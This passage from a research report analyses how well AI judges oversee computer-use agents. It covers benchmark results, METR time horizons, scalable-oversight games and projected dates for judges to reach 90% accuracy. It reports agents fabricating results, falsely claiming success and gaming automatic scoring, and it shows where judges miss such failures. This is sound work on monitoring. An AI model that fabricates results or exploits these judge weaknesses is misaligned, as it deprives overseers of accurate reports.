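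Wan and colleagues don't give a human score for the steps, so it is unclear how much of the gap people could close. On outcomes, an independent expert agreed with the final labels on 80.9% of runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, had a lower F1 than the expert (77.9 compared with 82.2). But the published figures imply a d′ of about 1.7 for both, which means Codex was stricter but about as good at telling successful runs from failed ones. Codex also had an advantage because the researchers had used the same Codex set-up to flag doubtful labels and then corrected 12 of them, which could account for up to four points of its accuracy.

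The labelling rule limits what we can learn about oversight from these scores. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step relies on its mistake. If an agent ignores a warning and nothing bad follows, the step counts as correct. Someone supervising a live agent would want to know about the ignored warning at once, before anyone can tell whether it mattered.

Noisy step labels can still be useful when averaged over a run. When Wan and colleagues trained an agent on presentation tasks, adding the average step score to the run's reward raised its success on unseen tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. When they rewarded each step by its own score, the change in success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six combinations of agent and application, with no consistent gain. Averaging over a run probably cancels many of the judge's errors, while rewarding single steps passes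 each error on to the agent.

### Tracking what an action changes

A judge could label many steps correctly just by recognising familiar screens. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when the same actions lead to a different result. It uses simple grid worlds in which an agent moves between rooms, handles objects, opens doors and avoids hazards. For each task, a planner produces a successful run. A second version hides some early evidence but still succeeds. A third, the counterfactual, replays the same actions in a changed world and fails. The simulator determines the outcome, so there are no human labelling errors.

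A judge gets a pair right only if it accepts the successful run and rejects its counterfactual. Flipping a coin for each run would get 25% of pairs right. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 32.2% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have scored low because it was strict. On the smaller original set, it accepted 25% of successes and rejected 92% of failures, compared with 75% and 50% for GPT-5.4. These figures give a d′ of about 0.7 for both judges, so neither could tell successes from failures well.

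Much of the difficulty is in reading the images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a description of the exact state, GPT-5.4's score on 98 pairs rose from 46.9% to 76.5%. It still got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong, and misread images can't explain those errors. Judges of computer use may have less trouble with perception, since they have been trained on far more web pages than grid worlds and can often read a page's text directly.

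The researchers also asked ten models to predict the next image after an action. *GridWM-Judge*, an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes this as a choice between four images, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored between 17.5% and 28.2%, and hiding the actions raised or lowered their scores by less than seven points, so there is no sign that they used the actions. *GridWM-Judge* reported that models with better predictions did not give more stable verdicts, and sometimes gave less stable ones. If the predictions of its 13 models were also close to chance, their ranking was mostly noise, and this result is weak evidence about whether prediction and stability are related.

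Stable verdicts can be misleading. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the frames were combined into one picture or sent separately, but only because it rejected nearly everything, accepting 6% of successful runs in both formats. GPT-4o accepted 28% in the combined format and 78% in the separate one. The size of that jump is uncertain because the prompts differed slightly between formats and the published percentages suggest only about 18 runs per model. Still, a judge's apparent progress could depend on how the tester presents the screenshots.

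### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that can't work out the state from images can inspect the environment directly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 155 tasks and 516 runs involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, and the judge could then open documents or query the database. For research tasks, the judge could visit web pages to check the agent's claims.

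Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a text model, from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so looking things up can compensate for a weaker model.

The F1 gains don't always come from accepting fewer failed runs. On spreadsheets, GPT-5-mini's false positive rate fell from 37% to 9%. But on file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted about half of the failed runs both with and without tools. Its F1 still rose by 12 points there because it wrongly rejected only 9% of successful runs, down from 30%.

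In every area, more than three-quarters of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Few came from choosing the wrong tool or none. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each file where it was. The judge found all seven pairs and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but then called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the run.

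F1 rose as Shi and colleagues raised the limit on turns in the environment, with the largest gains at low limits. Increasing reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 76.0 at medium effort to 73.8 at high effort.

But almost all of these are outcome judgements, and the final state shows little about how the agent reached it. If an agent reads a private file and closes it again, the machine may look untouched. Restoring the state also works only if the same actions always have the same effect, so the researchers left out office tasks where the effects varied. An overseer of agents on live websites often can't replay a run at all.

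### Judging from video alone

The judges described so far mostly receive the agent's actions, and often its reasoning too. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes both. Its judge, ExeVRM, receives only the user's instruction and a video with one screenshot per step. Because ExeVRM doesn't see the agent's log, a confident closing message there can't mislead it, and it works the same way for agents with different log formats.

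Most of the available recordings showed successful runs, so Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write different but plausible instructions for many recordings and mark the step where each mismatch first became clear. To fit long videos into memory, they discarded large uniform areas of the screen and any patch that had barely changed since the last version kept. This let them use sharper images, which raised success recall from 80.5% to 87.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

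That version reached 84.7% accuracy on 789 runs, against 75.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro, the best of the general models. But its lead comes entirely from the parts of the test where the researchers created failures by swapping instructions, as they did for training. On agents' real successes and failures, ExeVRM and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.5%, and Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1%. This part of the test covers only ten tasks, so the ranking could easily change, but it is the closest to what an overseer would face.

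Song and colleagues also tested how well ExeVRM could locate the first error in the video. They divided the overlap between the predicted and true time ranges by the total time the two ranges cover, and ExeVRM scored higher than every other model they tested. A human reviewer can start at the moment such a judge identifies.

Without the log, a model can miss a keyboard shortcut or a command that finishes between two screenshots, because these may leave no visible trace. The video contains nothing about why the agent acted. In this test, the models also saw at most 100 frames. The researchers sampled frames evenly from longer runs, so some steps were missing altogether.

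### Whether errors grow with run length

Neither *OSWorld-Pro* nor Wan and colleagues break down step-level accuracy by the length of the run, but their results contain some indirect evidence.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Sol with maximum reasoning misjudged 5.9% of all sub-goals, and its estimate of the percentage completed in each run was off by 7.0 points on average. The error in a run's estimate can't exceed the share of its sub-goals that Sol misjudged, so that share averaged at least 7% across runs. This is higher than the pooled 5.9%, which gives more weight to runs with many sub-goals, so Sol's error rate was higher in runs with few sub-goals. The difference is small and may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a strong judge becomes less accurate as sub-goals accumulate.

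Distracting screenshots seem to make weaker judges less accurate. In Wan and colleagues' test, they lowered the F1 of a judge based on Qwen3-VL-8B from 68 to 61. Precision dropped from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge became more lenient. GPT-4o had shown a similar weakness on ViSTa's order-only videos, where it lost about half its score by eight actions.

Even with a constant error rate, the number of errors grows with the number of steps. CUAStepBench runs average 20 steps, and the best judge raised a false alarm on about 4.4% of correct steps, or slightly less than once per run. At the same rates, a 100-step run would have about nine wrong steps, of which the judge would miss about five, and it would raise about four false alarms. Judges are now close to people at deciding which sub-goals an agent completed, even in runs averaging 55 steps. They are much worse at recognising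 impossible sub-goals and wasted steps, and the best of them misses more than half of the steps that do damage.

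## How fast the agents being judged are improving

If a judge misses half of an agent's wrong steps, it will miss more errors in a longer run. A forecast for judges therefore depends partly on how quickly agents take on longer tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

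### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The task set METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results.

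METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's scores:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t.

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β).

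The average β on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that β, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of under four minutes.

The last two figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. An agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore have a lower 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

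An agent's success rate varies widely between tasks near its 50% horizon, so the figure doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. This is partly because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go a program that a person would build up gradually. So a task that takes a person twelve times as long won't necessarily produce a record with twelve times as many steps for a judge to read.

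Programs score METR's tasks, but METR still has to check for agents that gamed the scoring. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by program, so the time horizon for work that a careful reviewer would accept is probably shorter than the published one.

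### From minutes to half a day

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. In later fits, the doubling time is about four months. The table lists some of the estimates.

| Model | 50% time horizon on software tasks |
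|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

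METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year earlier, had a time horizon of 50 minutes. Growth from there to the low end of the interval implies a doubling time of about four and a half months, and growth to the high end implies about two months. METR had run short of hard tasks, and for many of the longest ones it had only guesses of how long humans would take. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

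As the test saturated, small choices in the analysis mattered more. Barry (2026) reports in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. The estimates had been more stable a few months before, when METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

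### Longer tasks and open-ended ones

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement.

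In one of those tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Scoring an argument is more like judging an agent than writing a program is, because the scorer has to decide how good someone else's work is and no program can determine the answer. But most questions about an agent run have a factual answer somewhere in the record, whereas a philosophical argument has no screenshots to check it against. The result is therefore a better guide to grading efficiency or alignment, where the judges in *OSReward* were weak, than to judging whether an agent saved a file.

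Models may improve more slowly at judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Developers can train judges the same way when they know which runs succeeded, as they do when a program can reliably check the task, but they have less need of a judge for such tasks. The tasks that most need a judge are those without a checking program, and few training labels for them are easy to obtain.

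### Do equal multiples mean equal progress?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested whether the two rises are equally hard to achieve. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f that can be steep in some places and flat in others, as long as it never falls:

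ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

All 26 AI models share the same f, so it converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It rises in nearly a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks of 5 and 25 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

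Nguyen and Fithian's new curve predicted success on unseen task families better than METR's on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes recent horizons little. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability α directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled points almost matched METR's original chart. METR's trend is therefore still a good record of ability, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

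They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the conversion could turn flat or steep again for longer tasks. If tasks of 30 and 300 hours are about equally hard for AI, the horizon will jump, and a forecaster could mistake that for a jump in ability.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

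An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, agents may therefore have reached any given horizon about five months earlier or later than the chart indicates. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, which would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

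Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data. They matched past horizons equally well but gave very different forecasts of later ones, so a good fit to past data doesn't establish which forecast is right. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

### Computer use started about two years behind

Most runs in judge benchmarks come from agents that operate websites and desktop programs, but METR's horizons are for software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* Horizons for programming, mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an agent with a 100-minute horizon on programming tasks would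 have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on desktop tasks.

Inaccurate clicking was one possible cause of the agents' short horizons on OSWorld. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to this problem. But agents had similarly short horizons on WebArena, where they could read the page as text, so clicking was probably not the whole explanation.

Computer use was improving at about the same rate as programming. A fifty-fold gap is five to six doublings, which METR treated as a lag of about two years. If both trends had continued at four months per doubling, computer-use agents would reach the 100-minute mark in early 2027.

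This estimate is rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed the same β as for software and solved for the horizon that would produce each score. It estimated human times by dividing the length of demonstrations by 0.72, because people completed only 72% of the tasks. After July 2025, the horizon of computer-use agents had to pass through the range from 2 to 30 minutes. If difficulty rises as little with task length in that range as it does for software, the horizon could have grown quickly without much gain in ability.

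By September 2026, computer-use agents were completing fairly long tasks. On *OSWorld-Pro*, where runs averaged 55 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 finished every feasible sub-goal in 77.7% of runs. Converting that score to a time horizon would require human completion times. The score also depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, so some of the evidence about how fast these agents are improving is subject to the judge's errors.

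### Longer videos are barely harder

METR also tried to calculate a horizon for answering questions about videos, but gave up because video length hardly affected accuracy. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. In another collection, GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% between the shortest and longest videos.

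Long videos contain much footage irrelevant to the question, which could have hidden an effect of length. METR checked this by running GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, where annotators had marked the parts of the video needed for each answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 to a gain of 0.3.

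METR suggests that the number of reasoning steps needed to answer a question about a video does not grow with the video's length. A question that requires finding and comparing two moments involves one comparison whether they are a minute or an hour apart. An agent's long task differs because it is a chain of steps, and a mistake at almost any of them can spoil the result.

### Which of these is judging like?

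Judging an outcome can be much like answering a question about a video. If the user wanted a medium blue shirt delivered to an office, the judge has to check three or four things, however many pages the agent visited. A longer run just gives the judge more material to search for the evidence. This fits the results of judges that search well, such as *GUIDE*, which splits a run into sub-tasks and scored 93.2% on its longest runs. It also fits *OSReward*, where judges that saw only the last five screenshots struggled, since the evidence was less likely to be in those screenshots as runs got longer.

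Longer tasks usually come with longer requests. A twelve-hour assignment could easily have fifty requirements. If a judge assesses each one correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all fifty right about 36% of the time.

Process judgement is different because every step needs a verdict, but a judge can divide up the work. METR doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people could each take a part of it. Suppose a judge checks a run in blocks of ten steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless blocks. A run of 100 harmless steps has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The chance of catching a single harmful step doesn't change with the length of the run, as long as the harm is visible within its block. To keep the number of false alarms per run constant, the judge's false-alarm rate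 per block has to fall to a tenth each time runs become ten times as long.

Some errors span more than one block. An agent might copy a figure from the wrong year at step 12 and use it in a chart at step 800, and each step would look fine on its own. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A judge might have to follow much of the same chain to assess such a run properly, in which case judging would get harder as the task does. The most direct test would be to measure how judges' performance changes with the time the judged tasks take humans, but nobody seems to have done this.

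### Better agents leave different failures

As agents improve, a judge's failure recall, the share of failed runs it catches, can fall even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 95% of honest failures, where the agent admits defeat or runs out of steps, and 40% of false successes, where the agent wrongly claims to have finished the task. An early agent fails 50 runs out of 100, with 40 honest failures and 10 false successes. The judge catches 38 of the first kind and 4 of the second, so its failure recall is 84%. A later agent fails only 20 runs, 10 of each kind. The judge catches 13 or 14 of them, and its failure recall drops to about 68%. Honest failures probably also become rarer first in real agents. More than half of the runs in *AgentRewardBench* ended because the agent ran out of steps, which would happen less often with a better agent.

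This could be part of why the judges that Rosset and colleagues tested seemed to accept more failed runs from GPT-5 than from Fara-7B, though that comparison lacked human labels. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison using text records. The agents were four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, working on tasks where an agent might invent a result instead of admitting failure. Models of the same four sizes acted as judges. For each size of agent, the judges read 200 deceptive runs and 200 honest ones, so guessing would score 50%.

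Prompted judges were 78% to 85% accurate when judging the smallest agent and 62% to 71% accurate when judging the largest. Assuming they were neither lenient nor strict, their d′ fell by about half, from roughly 1.8 to 0.9. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but every type of prompted judge lost accuracy as the agents grew.

The pattern is less clear in their main experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged seven agents on three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers harmful actions, VitaBench covers users' constraints in tasks such as ordering food, and Deceivers covers invented results. The last column gives the accuracy of FormalJudge, the system Zhou and colleagues propose.

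| Agent | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers | Deceivers, FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 62.0% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 60.1% | 67.8% | 68.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 52.5% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 96.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 56.6% | 59.3% | 63.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 93.5% |

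The judge was less accurate on the frontier agents than on the smaller Qwen models on only one of the three benchmarks, Deceivers, although Zhou and colleagues write that accuracy is consistently lower on the frontier agents. Even on Deceivers, the gap holds only on average (62.5% for the frontier agents and 67.5% for the Qwen models), because the judge did slightly better on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Qwen 72B. On the other two benchmarks, the judge's average was five or six points higher on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude than on the Qwen agents. Deceivers is the closest of the three to the problem of false successes, so the lower accuracy there is still a bad sign for judges. The other two suggest that a stronger agent isn't harder to judge in every respect. Zhou and colleagues also found that elaborate fabrications were easier to detect than simple omissions, because fabrications leave more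 traces.

The labels are a larger problem because models, not people, decided which runs were deceptive or unsafe. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each read every run three times, and the majority verdict became the label. Yet when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested as a judge, it agreed with the labels it had helped produce only 53% to 74% of the time. Either the models had quite different instructions when labelling, or the verdicts are unstable. If the stronger agents' runs were also harder for the models to label, errors in the labels could explain some of the judges' apparent decline.

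FormalJudge held up much better on Deceivers. It has a language model break the user's request into small factual questions and answer them from the agent's actions and their results, ignoring the agent's explanations. The model then writes the request as logical rules in Dafny, a programming language for proofs, and a solver checks whether the facts satisfy them. In one example, the user has $800 for a trip to Paris and wants the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March and a flight that lands on 16 March, so the solver rejects the run.

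The proof is reliable only if the request is translated correctly. The rule in that example requires the hotel to start on *or after* the arrival day, so a booking from 18 March would pass even though it violates the user's instruction. Zhou and colleagues name mistakes in translating requests and in extracting facts as the main remaining sources of error. Extraction mistakes would probably be more common with screenshots, because the model would have to read the facts from images.

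### Progress on both sides

Engels and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. Each player has an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for its side of the game. If the overseer's score is D points higher, it wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model's score in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises roughly in a straight line as its general capability increases, and levels off once it has mastered the game. Engels and colleagues fitted these curves for several text games, including debate and the party game Mafia.

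A developer can use the same new model as both agent and judge, but general progress alone doesn't determine whether judges keep up, because the two scores can rise at different rates. Suppose that each step in general capability adds 50 points to the judge's score and 80 to the agent's. After ten steps on both sides, the judge has lost 300 points relative to the agent. If they started even, the judge now wins 15% of the time. If the two rates were swapped, it would win 85%.

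The games are only a rough model of computer use. They are short and have a clear winner, and the two sides have opposing aims, whereas most agents that falsely report success have just made a mistake. A judge can also have advantages that its model's general capability doesn't capture, such as access to the files an agent left behind.

The published scores allow a rough comparison of how fast agents and judges are improving. With β at 0.6 and a doubling every four months, an agent's odds of completing a task of fixed length rise about sixfold in a year, which would raise a 50% success rate to 86%. Over two years, the odds rise about 37-fold. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8, released about two years apart, scored 82.9% and 90.0% balanced accuracy on the full set of *OSReward*. The odds of a correct verdict therefore rose from about 4.8:1 to 9:1, slightly less than doubling.

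That comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage in two ways. Label errors limit their measured odds, so if one label in twenty were wrong, a perfect judge would score 19 to 1. The judges also all used the same simple design with five screenshots, while METR chooses and adjusts the software around each agent to get its best performance. But the comparison also favours the judges in one way, because the runs in *OSReward* were the same for both models, while judges in use will face longer runs from newer agents.

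## What dates the trends imply

A forecaster can estimate a date by drawing a line through past scores and finding where it reaches 90%. For one series of judges on one benchmark, that date ranges from mid-2026 to 2032, depending on which score is used. The scores below come from the results table in *OSReward* by Sun and colleagues, but the projected dates are this report's own calculations. These dates test how sensitive the method is to the choice of score and are not predictions.

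### Four OpenAI judges in order of release

OpenAI's main models form the longest series from one developer in that table. All scores here except those in the last column are for the hard subset, which has 86 successes and 198 failures.

| Judge | Released | Accuracy | Success / failure recall | Balanced accuracy | d′ | d′, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 39.4% | 90.7% / 17.2% | 53.9% | 0.38 | 2.35 |
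| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 58.1% | 43.0% / 64.6% | 53.8% | 0.20 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 63.0% | 62.8% / 63.1% | 63.0% | 0.66 | 2.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.3% | 66.3% / 67.7% | 67.0% | 0.88 | 2.56 |

Two-thirds of the gain in accuracy, and nearly all of the gain in failure recall, came between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4o at telling success from failure. It caught 94 more failures and wrongly rejected 41 more successes, about 48% of each group.

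Randomly changing 53% of GPT-4o's acceptances to rejections would make it almost as good a judge as GPT-5. It would then accept 43% of the successes, just as GPT-5 did, and reject about 61% of the failures, compared with GPT-5's 65%, a difference within sampling error. GPT-5's accuracy was still 19 points higher than GPT-4o's actual accuracy because 70% of the subset are failures, so a judge that rejects more runs will be right more often.

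Changing the prompt can shift a judge's strictness in the same way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts for models that judge text. Replacing the basic prompt with a longer one cut the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors that were lenient from 69% to 29%, while accuracy barely changed (94.8% and 93.1%).

The later gain reflects better discrimination between successes and failures. GPT-5.5 accepted 20 more of the successes than GPT-5 and also caught 6 more of the failures, and a change in strictness alone cannot improve both. On the full set, d′ rose by only about 0.2 in two years, all of it between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

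### Straight lines to 90%

The simplest projection uses only the first and last judges. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, balanced accuracy on the hard subset rose by 13.2 points in 8 months, or 1.65 points a month, which left it 23 points below the target. At that rate, it would reach the target in another 14 months, in June 2027. Measured from GPT-4o instead, the gain is 13.1 points in 23 months, or 0.57 points a month. The remaining 23 points would then take about 40 months, until August 2029.

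The same calculation for d′ uses a target of 2.56, which corresponds to 90% on both recalls. GPT-5.5 was 1.68 short. Closing that gap would take 20 months at the rate since GPT-5 (0.085 a month) and 77 months at the rate since GPT-4o (0.022 a month).

| Score projected to its target | Line from GPT-4o | Line from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, accuracy | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Hard subset, failure recall | early 2027 | early 2031 |
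| Hard subset, accuracy | late 2027 | late 2027 |
| Hard subset, balanced accuracy | 2029 | mid-2027 |
| Hard subset, d′ | 2032 | late 2027 |

Accuracy on the hard subset is probably the least dependable row, even though it gives the same date from either starting point. Its line from GPT-4o mostly measures models becoming stricter judges. Failure recall has the same flaw, and its two dates are four years apart because most of the increase in strictness had already happened by GPT-5.

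The trends in balanced accuracy and d′ give different dates for a different reason. Raising balanced accuracy from 50% to 67% requires d′ to rise by 0.88, but going from 67% to 90% requires a further 1.68. A linear trend in balanced accuracy therefore assumes that judges' underlying ability to tell runs apart will improve at an accelerating rate, while a linear trend in d′ assumes a constant rate. The four data points don't support one assumption over the other.

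### Sampling error and the choice of judges

The subset has only 86 successes, so sampling error alone makes these dates very uncertain. The ranges below assume that the sampling errors of the two judges on each line are independent. Both judges read the same runs, so some of the error probably cancels and the true ranges may be narrower.

| Line on the hard subset | Date | 95% range from sampling error |
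|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, from GPT-5 | June 2027 | late 2026 to early 2030 |
| Balanced accuracy, from GPT-4o | August 2029 | late 2027 to 2035 |
| d′, from GPT-5 | December 2027 | early 2027 to early 2032 |
| d′, from GPT-4o | September 2032 | late 2028 to never |

The last range has no end because d′ may not have risen at all between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. The measured rise was 0.50, with a margin of error of 0.54.

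The choice of judges affects the date as much. The series above leaves out GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which was very strict and had a balanced accuracy of 53.8% on the hard subset. A line from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 reaches 90% in November 2026. A least-squares line through all five OpenAI judges, which gives the early ones full weight, reaches it in late 2031. For Anthropic, a line through Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 68.6% in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.7% in May, reaches 90% in late 2030.

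Release date is also a poor guide to how good a judge is. OpenAI released GPT-5 together with two smaller versions, and both scored higher than GPT-5 on the hard subset. GPT-5-mini had a balanced accuracy of 62.8% and GPT-5-nano 59.5%, compared with 53.8% for GPT-5. A forecaster who used GPT-5-mini to represent August 2025 would have seen only four points of progress by the following April.

### Where d′ goes wrong

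The small GPT-5 models' results also show a weakness in d′. GPT-5-nano's d′ on the hard subset is about 0.96, higher than GPT-5.5's. On the full set, Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest d′ of any judge mentioned here, about 3.1, but its balanced accuracy is only 79.8% because it accepted 40% of the failures along with nearly every success.

Noise is part of the explanation because Qwen3-VL-8B rejected only about one of the 440 successes, and a few more rejections would have cut its d′ sharply. The bell-curve model is probably also wrong for these runs because it assumes that failures form a single group with the same spread as successes. Real failures include both obvious ones, where the agent gave up, and false successes that look like finished work. A very lenient judge can catch the obvious failures while accepting every success, and the formula then overstates its discrimination. GPT-4o is also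 lenient, so its d′ may be inflated, and the slow line to 2032 may underestimate the rate of progress.

Three of the judges in the table allow a comparison that needs no bell curves. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each accepted 90.7% of the hard successes, so they differ only in how many failures they caught:

- GPT-4o (May 2024) caught 34 of 198, or 17.2%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) caught 61, or 30.8%.
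- Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) caught 90, or 45.5%.

Failure recall rose by 28.3 points in the 21 months between the first model and the last. At that rate it would reach 90% in November 2028. Projecting the z-scores instead of the percentages gives January 2029, so the choice of scale hardly matters. Allowing for sampling error, the range runs from about the end of 2027 to the summer of 2030. The trend line also joins models from different developers, which are comparable only because their success recalls happen to match. It does show that judges improved while OpenAI's main models seemed to make no progress.

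### How hard the runs are

A forecast of accuracy on the full set depends mostly on the easy runs, because the hard subset makes up only 28% of the set. GPT-4o was already right on about 97% of the runs outside the hard subset, and GPT-5.5 on about 98%. A judge that is right on 98% of those runs needs only about 69% accuracy on the hard ones to reach 90% overall.

The benchmark's designers could have chosen a different share of hard runs. If hard runs made up 10% of the mix, GPT-4o would have scored about 91% and passed in May 2024. If they made up half, a judge would need to score about 82% on them to pass, a level the accuracy line reaches in spring 2027. Raising the share from 10% to half would by itself delay the date by about three years.

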